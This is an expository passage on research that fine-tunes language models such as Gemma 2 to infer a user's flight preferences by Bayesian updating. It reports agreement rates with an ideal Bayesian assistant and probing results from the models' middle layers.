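Other researchers train existing language models to behave as if they followed Bayes' rule. Linlu Qiu and colleagues designed a task in which a model recommends one of three flights to a user in each of five rounds. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user has fixed preferences that the model is not given, but after each round the model is shown which flight the user wanted. Because there are only a few hundred possible sets of preferences, an ideal assistant can use Bayes' rule to calculate the exact probability of each.

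*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared two fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion weights. One was trained to copy the ideal assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes, and the other was trained on the flights users wanted. On new conversations, the first agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time and the second 69%, while the original model was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The first version probably agreed more often because the assistant's recommendations reflect only the evidence available so far, while the user's true choice also depends on preferences that nobody could yet have inferred.

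Tsvilodub and colleagues then used probes to decode probabilities for the user's preferences from the middle layers of both trained versions. These beliefs were closer to the ideal assistant's in the model that had copied it. Transferring them into the other model improved its recommendations, but not to the same level. The models therefore did more than imitate the assistant's final choices, at least in part.

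Here Bayes' rule describes how a model should update its estimate of a user's preferences during a conversation. Unlike in Bayesian adapters, the weights remain a point estimate. The set of possible preferences is small and known in advance.
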